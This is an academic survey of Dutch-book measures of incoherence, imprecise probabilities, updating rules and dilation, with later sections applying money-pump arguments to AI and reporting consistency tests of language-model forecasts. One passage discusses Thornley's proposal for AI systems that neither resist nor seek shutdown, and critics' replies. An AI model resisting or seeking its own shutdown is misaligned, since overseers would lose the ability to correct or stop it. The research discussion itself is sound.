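Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, considers Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 in a coin landing heads and 0.2 in it landing tails. An opponent buys two 1-dollar bets from him, one on each outcome, for 0.20 each. Joshua collects 0.40 and must pay out 1, so he loses 0.60. Since the total stake is 2, his degree of incoherence is 0.3. If he raised both credences to $x$, still below 1/2, his degree of incoherence would be $(1-2x)/2$.

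The relative size of the loss depends on what it is divided by. If each party sets aside the most it can lose on each bet, Joshua sets aside 0.80 per bet and the opponent 0.20. Joshua's loss is then 0.375 of what he set aside, while the same amount, as the opponent's profit, is 1.5 times what the opponent set aside.

Konek argues that such measures do not show how well credences guide action. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads and must choose between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Given the chance of heads, the second is better, with an expected payoff of 4.6 against 3.8, and Joshua's credence of 0.2 in heads leads him to choose it. Moving both his credences towards 0.5 would steadily reduce his incoherence, but once his credence in heads passed 1/3, it would lead him to choose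 the worse option. Raising only his credence in tails, towards 0.8, would also reduce his incoherence, and he would still choose the better option.

In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999) extend the approach to cases where buying and selling prices can differ. Their two indices are the agent's rate of loss in a Dutch book and the opponent's rate of profit. Both require a Dutch book, so neither detects incoherence in prices that avoid sure loss. The agent that pays 0.3 for $a$, 0.3 for $b$ and 0.5 for "$a$ or $b$" scores 0 on both, the same as an agent with coherent prices.

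In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares measures based on Dutch books with measures of the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and recommends one of each kind. Joshua's loss of 0.3 equals the distance from 0.2 to 0.5, as the earlier result on capped stakes implies. For buying prices alone, the loss and the distance can differ. The coherent prices nearest to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 are about 0.267, 0.267 and 0.533. Each price changes by 1/30, so the distance is 1/30, although the sure loss is 0.

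An index based on bets can produce the same figure if the opponent may reverse one purchase, as in Walley's coherence test. The opponent would earn 0.1 on a total stake of 3 by selling the agent the bets on $a$ and $b$ and buying "$a$ or $b$" at the agent's buying price. This 1/30 measures how badly the agent's judgements fit together, but no opponent can collect it.

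## Sure loss and coherence when beliefs are updated

The bettor at the urn has a precise price of 0.30 for a bet on red. Suppose she must also say what she would pay for that bet if she learned that the ball is not blue. Given her other prices, coherence allows only 0.30. Avoiding sure loss allows any price up to 1.

### Conditional prices

An agent's conditional lower prevision $\underline{P}(f|B)$ is the highest price below which it commits to buy $f$, with the trade called off unless $B$ occurs. Buying $f$ for $x$ on these terms yields $I_B(f-x)$, which is 0 if $B$ does not occur. One can also read $\underline{P}(f|B)$ as the price the agent would pay after learning $B$ and nothing else. Miranda and Zaffalon note that both readings describe the agent's present opinions. Concluding that the agent will act on them later requires a further assumption.

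The generalised Bayes rule connects conditional prices to unconditional ones:

$$\underline{P}\big(I_B\,[f-\underline{P}(f|B)]\big)=0.$$

In other words, if the agent buys $f$ at its conditional price, the resulting called-off bet must be worth exactly 0 at the agent's unconditional prices. If $B$ has a positive lower probability, only one conditional price satisfies the equation. It is the lowest expected payoff of $f$ across the credal set after updating each distribution on $B$ by Bayes' rule.

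In the urn example, suppose the bettor buys the bet on red for $x$, and the trade is called off if the ball is blue. She gets $1-x$ on red, $-x$ on yellow and 0 on blue. Her unconditional price for this gamble is $0.3(1-x)-0.7x$, or $0.3-x$, which is zero at $x=0.30$, so her conditional price must be 0.30. A conditional price of 0.20 would be too low, because the called-off bet at 0.25 is worth 0.05 by her unconditional prices and she should take it. If she named 0.80, she would accept the called-off bet at 0.79, although by her unconditional prices she should require a payment of 0.49 to take it. Neither mistake gives her a sure loss, because there may be no yellow balls. Any ball that is not blue would then be red, which is compatible with any conditional price up to 1.

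Coherence is less strict when the lower probability of $B$ is 0. Suppose an agent has no idea whether someone will toss a coin, but considers heads and tails equally probable if they do. Every price from 0 to 1/2 for a bet on heads, given a toss, satisfies the generalised Bayes rule. Miranda (2008), in *Updating coherent previsions on finite spaces*, identifies the ends of such a range. The lowest price, 0, is the natural extension, which here treats the agent as knowing nothing about how the coin would land. The highest, 1/2, is the regular extension, which drops the distributions that give $B$ probability 0 and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

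### Several conditions at once

An agent may have prices under many different conditions, and an opponent can combine them. Let $G_i=I_{B_i}[f_i-\underline{P}(f_i|B_i)]$ be the agent's gain from buying $f_i$ at its conditional price. The tests have a common form:

$$\max_{\omega\in S}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i G_i(\omega)-\lambda_0 G_0(\omega)\Big]\ \ge\ 0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

They differ in whether they include the comparison with one more purchase, $G_0$, and in which states $S$ contains. Miranda and Zaffalon (2009), in *Natural extension as a limit of regular extensions*, define four conditions for finite spaces, assuming that the agent's prices under each condition are coherent by themselves:

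| | $S$ contains all states | $S$ contains only states where some bet goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases only ($\lambda_0=0$) | Avoiding uniform sure loss | Avoiding partial loss |
| Purchases compared with one more | Weak coherence | Coherence |

Coherence implies the other three conditions. Weak coherence and avoiding partial loss each imply avoiding uniform sure loss, but neither implies the other.

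The choice of states matters because an agent neither gains nor loses in a state where all its bets are called off. If a test covers all states, one such state is enough for a combination of bets to pass, however much the agent loses in the others.

An example that Miranda takes from Walley shows the difference. Two dials each show 1, 2 or 3, and an agent is certain that both show 3. It also has opinions about what would be true otherwise:

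- If the first dial shows 1, the second certainly shows 1.
- If the second shows 1, the first certainly shows 2.
- If the first shows 2, the second certainly shows 2.
- If the second shows 2, the first certainly shows 1.

These opinions are weakly coherent, because each is compatible with the distribution that makes both dials show 3. But suppose an opponent sells the agent a bet on each of the four statements for 0.99, with each bet off if its condition fails. If both dials show 1, the agent gains 0.01 on the first bet and loses 0.99 on the second. If the first dial shows 1 and the second shows 3, only the first bet goes ahead, and the agent loses 0.99. The agent loses at least 0.98 unless both dials show 3, when all four bets are off. The agent therefore fails to avoid partial loss and is incoherent.

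The agent's plans for the unexpected cases contradict one another, even though it is certain that this loss will not happen.

Miranda proves that on finite spaces such differences arise only from conditioning on events of probability zero, which for imprecise prices means *lower* probability zero. Weakly coherent prices are coherent if they fit an unconditional lower prevision that gives every conditioning event a positive lower probability. When weakly coherent prices incur a partial loss, the states in which the loss occurs have upper probability zero, as in the example.

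Other failures of coherence can involve events that the agent considers quite possible. In another of Miranda's examples, the agent is certain that the first dial shows 3 and that the second shows either 2 or 3, but has no opinion about which. The event that the second dial shows 3 therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The agent is also certain that the second dial shows 1 if the first does, that the first shows 2 if the second shows 1, and that the second shows 3 if the first shows 2. Together, these certainties commit it to paying almost 1 for a bet that the first dial does not show 1, given that the second shows 3. Yet it will pay nothing for that bet, so its prices are not coherent, although they are weakly coherent and avoid partial loss.

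Miranda and Zaffalon (2009) explain coherence without referring to called-off bets. Conditional prices on a finite space are coherent exactly when they are the limits of coherent prices obtained by applying Bayes' rule to a sequence of credal sets. The original four opinions about the dials fail this test because Bayes' rule could produce them in the limit only if the outcome (1, 1) became vastly more probable than (1, 2), (1, 2) than (2, 2), (2, 2) than (2, 1), and (2, 1) than (1, 1), which is impossible.

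### Three updating rules

The generalised Bayes rule has rivals, some of which give narrower ranges. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare it with Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, and with the geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed as an alternative to Dempster's. For an event $A$ and evidence $B$, the rules use these formulas, with minima and maxima over the credal set:

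| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | Lower probability: $\min\,[P(A\cap B)/P(B)]$ |
| Dempster's | Upper probability: $\max P(A\cap B)\,/\,\max P(B)$ |
| Geometric | Lower probability: $\min P(A\cap B)\,/\,\min P(B)$ |

In each case, the other end of the range is 1 minus the corresponding figure for not-$A$.

Gong and Meng test the rules on an old puzzle. Three prisoners are due to die, but one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner 1 asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard answers truthfully. If prisoner 2 is to live, the guard must name 3, and if prisoner 3 is to live, he must name 2. If prisoner 1 is to live, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let $\delta$ be the probability that he would name 2. After he names 2, prisoner 1's probability of survival is

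$$\frac{\delta/3}{\delta/3+1/3}=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

This is 1/3 if the guard has no preference, but the story does not say that he has none. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Before the answer | After "2 will die" | After "3 will die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule leads to a sure loss. Before the guard answers, the agent sells an opponent a bet on prisoner 1's survival for 0.34. Afterwards, the agent buys the same bet back for 0.49, whichever prisoner the guard names, losing 0.15. Under the geometric rule, the agent would buy the bet for 0.33 and later sell it for 0.01, losing 0.32.

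Each rule relies on assumptions that cannot be true together. An agent that follows Dempster's rule reasons after each answer as though the guard was bound to give that answer if prisoner 1 was to live, but he cannot have been bound to give both answers. Either of the agent's conditional prices would avoid sure loss if it were the only one. For example, a price of 1/2 after "2 will die" is compatible with $\delta=1$. That price is still incoherent, because the generalised Bayes rule requires a buying price of 0.

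An agent that uses the generalised Bayes rule can't lose in this way. Under a distribution that gives $A$ its lower probability, the probability of $A$ is an average of its probabilities given each possible piece of evidence. If the new lower probability exceeded the old one by some fixed amount whatever the evidence, this average would also exceed the old lower probability, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to upper probabilities, so the range cannot become narrower at both ends for every possible piece of evidence.

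The drawback of this safety is that the generalised Bayes rule gives ranges at least as wide as those of the other two rules. An agent that starts with a range from 0 to 1 for an event can never narrow it by this rule. Gong and Meng illustrate this with a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, about which an agent knows nothing, and the toss of a fair coin. A witness reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2, while the generalised Bayes rule leaves the range at 0 to 1. The answer of 1/2 is right if the witness somehow knew that the coin decided the fight. But if the witness just happened to see both events, the coin may be no evidence about the fight, and the range from 0 to 1 is then more sensible.

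Gong and Meng conclude that users of imprecise probabilities must "accept intrinsic contradictions". Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, disagrees. He argues that if avoiding sure loss is a basic principle, it rules out Dempster's rule and the geometric rule except in special cases where they are guaranteed to avoid it. One such case is when the agent has a precise probability for each possible piece of evidence, since all three rules then give the same result. Gong and Meng accept that a sure loss is unacceptable if the probabilities are betting prices. They are less worried about it if the ranges are estimates of an unknown true probability, because two valid estimates of the same quantity need not overlap.

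### Dilation

The generalised Bayes rule turned prisoner 1's precise probability of 1/3 into a range from 0 to 1/2, whatever the guard said. This is an example of dilation, in which the range for an event widens whichever piece of evidence the agent receives.

Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, give a more extreme example. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the tosses may be connected in some unknown way, so the probability $p$ of two heads may be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The probability of heads on the second toss is then $2p$ if the first lands heads and $1-2p$ if it lands tails. Either way, it may be anything from 0 to 1. After seeing the first toss, an agent that was willing to trade a bet on heads on the second at 1/2 has a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1.

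Dilation does not expose the agent to a sure loss. Gong and Meng point out that a wider range only leads the agent to decline later bets. If the agent buys a bet on the second toss for 0.49 and then sees the first toss, it will not sell the bet back for less than 1.

It can still miss a sure gain, just as the agent offered Elga's two bets can. Suppose it sells a bet on heads on the second toss for 0.51. After the first toss, someone offers to sell the bet back to it for 0.40. Buying it back would guarantee a profit of 0.11, but its buying price for the bet is now 0, so it may refuse.

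An agent may even pay to avoid the evidence. Suppose it can buy the bet on the second toss for 0.40 after the first toss, and it chooses the option with the highest minimum expected payoff. If it sees the first toss, its minimum expected gain from the bet is −0.40, so it declines. If it doesn't look, it buys the bet for an expected gain of 0.10. It would therefore pay up to 0.10 not to look. If it pays 0.09, it ends up 0.09 worse off in every state than if it had looked and bought the bet anyway. This is wasteful but not a sure loss, because the agent still gains 0.51 if the second toss lands heads.

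Wheeler blames the choice of decision rule for this behaviour. He keeps the generalised Bayes rule and points out that under some decision rules for imprecise probabilities, free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. He admits that no single decision rule is clearly best. He thinks dilation seems paradoxical because people assume that the two events are independent when the example leaves this open. Under some distributions in the coin's credal set, heads on the first toss raises the probability of heads on the second, and under others it lowers that probability.

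Dilation also causes problems outside betting. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) connects it with the failure of two standard postulates for revising beliefs. An agent can lose precision even when the new information is consistent with everything it already accepts. The paper leaves open whether to stop requiring the postulates in every case or to reject conditioning as a reasonable way to revise beliefs.

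### Conglomerability and infinitely many bets

With finitely many possible pieces of evidence, an agent with coherent precise prices never has an unconditional price outside the range of its conditional ones. De Finetti discovered in 1930 that this can fail when there are infinitely many. Pelessoni and Vicig reconstruct one of his examples. Someone chooses a positive whole number at random, and an agent gives the event that it is odd a probability of 1/2. Now divide the numbers into groups of three, each with one odd number and two even ones:

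$$\{1,2,4\},\quad \{3,6,8\},\quad \{5,10,12\},\ \dots$$

The number must belong to one of these groups, and given any one of them, the agent's probability that the number is odd is 1/3. Yet before learning which group contains the number, the agent's probability that it is odd is 1/2.

A precise price is conglomerable for a given division of the possibilities if it is no lower than the lowest conditional price and no higher than the highest. In terms of desirable gambles, if the agent would accept a gamble on condition that $B$ occurs, for every $B$ in the division, it must also accept the gamble unconditionally. This follows from the combination principle when the division is finite, but it is an additional axiom when the division is infinite. Walley accepts this axiom, and Williams does not.

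A Dutch book against de Finetti's agent needs infinitely many called-off bets. The agent buys a bet on "odd" for 0.49 and agrees, for every group, to sell the same bet for 0.34 if the number is in that group. It loses 0.15 whichever number comes up. If the opponent could use only finitely many of these called-off bets, some odd numbers would lie outside all the groups involved, and if one of them came up, the agent would collect 1 on its unconditional bet and gain 0.51. Pelessoni and Vicig show that the agent's probabilities are therefore coherent in de Finetti's sense, which allows only finite combinations of bets.

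Walley objects that prices like these incur a sure loss. He allows an infinite sum of conditional bets because only one of them ever goes ahead, so the agent's total gain is always well defined. Pelessoni and Vicig reply that this test already assumes conglomerability, so it can't be used against someone who rejects conglomerability. Their minimum requirement is that no finite combination of bets leads to a sure loss.

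Miranda and Zaffalon's paper on conglomerable coherence describes a newer argument that does not require offering infinitely many bets at once. Suppose the agent's conditional prices also determine what it will do after learning which group the number is in. An opponent can then sell the agent the bet on "odd" for 0.49, wait until the agent learns the group, and buy the bet back for 0.34. The opponent makes only two trades, although the agent must have a policy for infinitely many groups. The argument does not apply to an agent that treats its conditional prices only as present commitments to called-off bets.

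Conglomerability also makes the theory harder to use. Under Williams's definition, coherent conditional prices always have a natural extension and correspond to a set of precise conditional previsions, but Walley's definition guarantees neither. Miranda and Zaffalon show that Walley's definition also misses some consequences of conglomerability. They propose a stronger definition, which agrees with Walley's when every condition has a positive lower probability or when each partition of the possibilities refines the one before.

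The two theories agree when there are finitely many states. For infinite spaces, *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) takes a position between Walley's and Williams's, requiring an agent's opinions to be conglomerable only for the partitions on which the agent intends to condition.

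## What exploitation arguments show about AI reasoners

Philosophers use exploitation arguments to work out what rationality requires, but some AI researchers use them to predict how advanced AI will behave. A system that others can lead into certain losses is less capable than it could be, so developers and competition will tend to remove the weakness. If only agents that maximise expected utility lack this weakness, very capable AI systems will behave as though they maximise expected utility. Steve Omohundro gave an argument of this kind in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in later essays. An agent that maximises expected utility has a precise price for every gamble, so if the prediction is right, advanced AI will have no gap between its buying and selling prices.

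### Bales's three premises

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument for AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans. It starts from a representation theorem, which states that an agent acts as though it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
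- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is probable enough, and keep B when C is probable enough.

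The argument needs three premises, all of which Bales rejects: some series of trades guarantees a loss to any agent that violates an axiom, capable AI must avoid such losses, and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

An agent can violate continuity without exposing itself to a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would still pay a whole penny if the risk were 0.01% or any smaller number. The agent gets a lower risk in return for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed, though the choice may look foolish. Bales adds that a capable AI might well behave like this, for instance if it gave infinite weight to preventing infinite suffering.

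This failure of continuity makes no difference to the choice between avoiding sure loss and coherence, because an agent's prices don't show whether she satisfies continuity. The bettor at the urn has a buying price of 0 for a ticket that bets on yellow. Suppose she would accept the ticket as a gift, so that she prefers it to nothing, and prefers nothing to losing 1. She still won't commit to a lottery that gives her the ticket with probability $p$ and otherwise costs her 1, even if $p$ is very close to 1, because there may be no yellow balls. This violates continuity, but her buying price would also be 0 if she refused the gift.

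Bales's objections to the premise about capable AI apply more widely. Company boards face strong competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can make a board prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to use it and can offer the right trades. People who take advantage of others usually rely on deception, force or better information, and maximising expected utility does not protect against those. Removing every exploitable preference takes effort that could go into other abilities, and the full calculation is intractable when an agent distinguishes very many states. Bales thinks it plausible that these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker claim that AI will come closer to expected-utility maximisation than it otherwise would, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk.

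The premise about prediction fails because we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple might simply value having each item at that particular time. The same kind of reinterpretation could make accepting a Dutch book rational. The theory of gambles rules this out by stating every payoff in units of utility, but someone predicting what an AI system will do has to find out what the system values.

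### Preferences and desirable gambles

Completeness matters most for imprecise prices, because it rules them out. To see why, we can translate preferences into desirable gambles. An agent prefers $f$ to $g$ if it would accept $f-g$, the result of giving up $g$ to get $f$. Each axiom then has a counterpart:

| Axiom | Counterpart for gambles | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity and independence | The agent may scale and combine acceptable gambles | With dominance, coherence |
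| Completeness | For each gamble, the agent accepts it, accepts its opposite, or is indifferent | Precise prices |
| Continuity | An acceptable gamble stays acceptable if it becomes slightly worse | None |

The combination principle follows in three steps. Suppose an agent prefers $f$ to nothing and $g$ to nothing. By independence, it prefers half a unit each of $f$ and $g$ to half a unit of $g$ alone, and half a unit of $g$ to nothing. By transitivity, it prefers half a unit of each to nothing. If independence also works in reverse, the agent prefers a whole unit of each to nothing. Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda have proved more generally that the theory of incomplete preferences with independence is equivalent to the theory of coherent sets of desirable gambles.

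An agent can have incomplete preferences even when its beliefs are precise. For example, it may know exactly how probable each outcome is and still be unable to rank two very different goods. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, allows for this by removing completeness from a standard set of axioms. The result is a convex set of expected utilities in which the utilities can vary as well as the probabilities.

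Bales accepts that there are exploitation arguments for transitivity and independence, citing Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Gustafsson's arguments assume that preferences are complete, so anyone using them to support coherence must first show that an agent needs complete preferences. Showing this would already rule out imprecise prices, because an agent with complete preferences has precise prices. For precise prices, avoiding sure loss and coherence are the same condition.

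### A money pump for completeness

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it had at the start. Ruth Chang suggested this one in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it. Applied to the bettor at the urn, who will buy a bet on yellow at 0 and sell it at 0.70, it works as follows:

1. She has 0.35 in cash. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 on yellow in exchange for it. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept.
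2. Someone then offers her 0.34 for the ticket. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.

If she accepts both offers, she loses 0.01 for certain. Her prices still avoid sure loss, because she was not committed to either trade. If the possibility of this loss makes her irrational, then every agent whose buying and selling prices differ is irrational too, since someone can always sell the agent a gamble at a price inside the gap and buy it back for slightly less. So if the pump works, it supports precise prices but does not distinguish coherent imprecise prices from incoherent ones.

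The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the pump doesn't work, and that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorems people cite to show that agents must maximise expected utility for this reason prove other things. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms and do not involve losses. De Finetti's theorem is about losses, but it constrains degrees of belief and not preferences in general. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with undominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

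An agent can avoid the pump by never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a bettor who has given up 0.35 for the ticket will refuse to sell it for 0.34. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she has no preference between the ticket and 0.34.

The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what trades are coming. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would force it to act against its preferences only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both later options were worse and taken A.

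John Wentworth and David Lorell take the opposite view in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had earlier described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and had seen nothing exploitable in this. Nate Soares then persuaded him that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. The danger is clearest for an agent that refuses any trade it doesn't prefer. Suppose the bettor has 0.35 and knows that someone will pay 0.36 for the ticket. If she refuses to exchange her cash for the ticket, she misses a certain gain of 0.01. This happens only if she judges each trade by itself, because if she looks ahead, she is comparing 0.36 with 0.35.

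Others in the discussion argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build a similar agent with complete preferences, and that the second agent would often be simpler. This may be a reason to expect AI systems to have complete preferences, but the argument doesn't involve exploitation.

### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, states this defence formally. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and avoids any of them that an earlier alternative strictly dominated. He proves that agents using the rule are opportunistic, whether they follow the plan that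 looks best at each step or reason backwards from their last choice.

To be unexploitable, even a shortsighted agent needs only Suzumura consistency, which means that no chain of preferences leads back to its starting point if any link in the chain is strict. Preferences have this property exactly when they can be extended to complete and transitive ones, just as prices avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution fits them. Transitivity, like coherence, is a stronger requirement, because the agent must actually have the preferences that its other preferences imply. Petersen's main results do not need transitivity. If the parallel holds, the threat of forced losses supports only the requirement to avoid sure loss.

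Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has refused Elga's bet against rain must accept his bet on rain, although it could have refused that bet if it had been the only offer. Elga objected to the same difference in Sally's case. Someone who shares his objection will think the rule's protection doesn't justify this difference.

Petersen's proofs for trees with uncertain events assume precise probabilities, so they cover only agents whose preferences are incomplete solely because of what they value. Agents with imprecise probabilities also face the problem of dilation. His results for trees without uncertain events still apply to the urn if we treat the ticket itself as an outcome and the bettor learns nothing between trades.

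Interest in incomplete preferences comes partly from Thornley's proposal for AI systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown. An agent that lacks a preference between a long and a short run would have no reason to give anything up to change which one it gets. Critics worry that avoiding money pumps would gradually destroy this lack of preference, as each refusal closes off more options. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that an agent that knows all the choices it will face picks one of several permissible plans and follows it, just as a mule that cannot compare hay with water can still walk to one of them. If unforeseen options appear, earlier choices can restrict later ones, but he proves that some choices will always remain arbitrary.

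In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth replies that this only moves the problem to the start. After choosing a plan, the agent acts as though its preferences were complete, and its behaviour is what matters for shutdown. Bales, who wants to predict how AI systems behave, also suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Thornley asks instead whether these systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility. So an agent that follows a safe policy may have incomplete preferences that an observer would find hard to detect.

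### Opponents in deployment

These defences require an agent to remember what it has turned down. A language model that answers different people in separate sessions has no such memory unless its developers provide one. Someone can ask it the same question in many ways, note the answers, and then deal with whichever copy gave the answer most useful to them. Bales mentions that an adversary might also obtain an AI system's source code, which would make its exploitable preferences easier to find.

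A model's inconsistent probabilities can cause harm without a hostile opponent, because different users may act on different answers. If a model tells one department of a company that an event has a probability of 0.6 and tells another 0.4, the departments may make contradictory plans.

Dragonevskiy shows how standard training could cause this. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it. Each group writes in its own style 60% of the time and in the other group's style 40%. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked in the asserting group's style and 0.4 when asked in the denying group's style. An opponent who could trade bets on the claim at these prices would buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and keep 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. The model's behaviour is reasonable as a prediction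 of text, because style is evidence about which group the author belongs to. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim, and neither more data nor a larger model removes the gap between the two probabilities.

In tests on open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing formats or comparing statements with their negations. Training a model against an opponent that searched for such profits cut the profits from negation by a factor of about 100, but half of these runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. At 7 billion parameters, near-zero incoherence came with near-certainty on most questions, and a model can avoid Dutch books this way even when its answers are wrong.

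### Consistency tests of forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to evaluate forecasts before the outcomes were known. They took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, generated more from news articles, and combined them into logically related groups. They then asked the model each question in a group separately. Their ten checks include whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, whether two wordings of a question get the same answer, and whether conditional probabilities are consistent with unconditional ones.

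Their measure of inconsistency is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts with the model's probabilities as its prices and adjusts them as people trade. Moving the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns the trader $\log p' - \log p_0$ if the event happens, and $\log(1-p')-\log(1-p_0)$ if not. If the model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains about 0.01 either way. In general, for answers $p$ and $q$ to a question and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

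$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they give a profit of about 0.057. The measure is designed to be stricter near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can mean a large difference in odds.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. These are the rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024:

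| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings | 56% | 53% |
| One event implies another | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% |

More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome (lower is better). For the conditional check, the correlation between violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions, so not every check is informative. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

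One AI forecaster corrects its answers by trading them against one another. This made it more consistent on the consistency checks used for the corrections, but not reliably on others, and did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks without being accurate, by answering 50% to every question.

### Current models

Checking a model's answers in pairs and triples can miss inconsistencies among larger sets of answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore use a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit from all of a model's answers together. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges and in combinations of them. This makes 14 events,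 and in the main test the model judged each one in a separate session.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

In further tests, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's answers depended on how the questions were asked. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, made its answers less coherent. Random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence, because 95% of its answers were the same in all five runs. When it judged all 14 events in one session, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model can evidently produce coherent numbers when it receives related questions together, but users in separate sessions don't present them that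 way.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and was a sign that the answer was wrong. It was unrelated to the length of a model's reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books when AI agents update on evidence. It checks whether they give an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it, and whether their probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1.

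### What a single number cannot show

All these tests ask for one probability per event and let the opponent take either side of the bet, which makes each answer a precise price even if the model's opinion is imprecise. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes such tests as a way to evaluate models without knowing the right answers. It relies on de Finetti's theorem that precise prices avoid sure loss exactly when they are coherent, so the tests cannot find prices that meet one condition but not the other.

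The difference affects what counts as an error. In Andrews and Sarkar's main example, a model gives probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. An opponent who buys a third of a unit of each separate bet and sells a third of the combined bet makes a sure profit of about 0.011. But if these three numbers were only buying prices, they would be coherent, since a coherent agent may pay more for a combined bet than the total it would pay for the parts.

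For buying prices, the usual checks become:

| Events | Precise prices | Buying prices that avoid sure loss | Coherent buying prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and not-$A$ | Add up to 1 | Add up to at most 1 | Add up to at most 1 |
| Two wordings of $A$ | Equal | Need not be equal | Equal |
| $A$, and $B$, which $A$ implies | $A$ costs no more than $B$ | Either may cost more | $A$ costs no more than $B$ |
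| Exclusive $A$ and $B$, and "$A$ or $B$" | Parts add up to the whole | Parts add up to at most 1 | Parts add up to at most the whole |

No buying price may exceed 1, and coherence also rules out negative prices. The second and third checks could reveal a model that avoids sure loss without being coherent, but only if the model were asked for buying prices.

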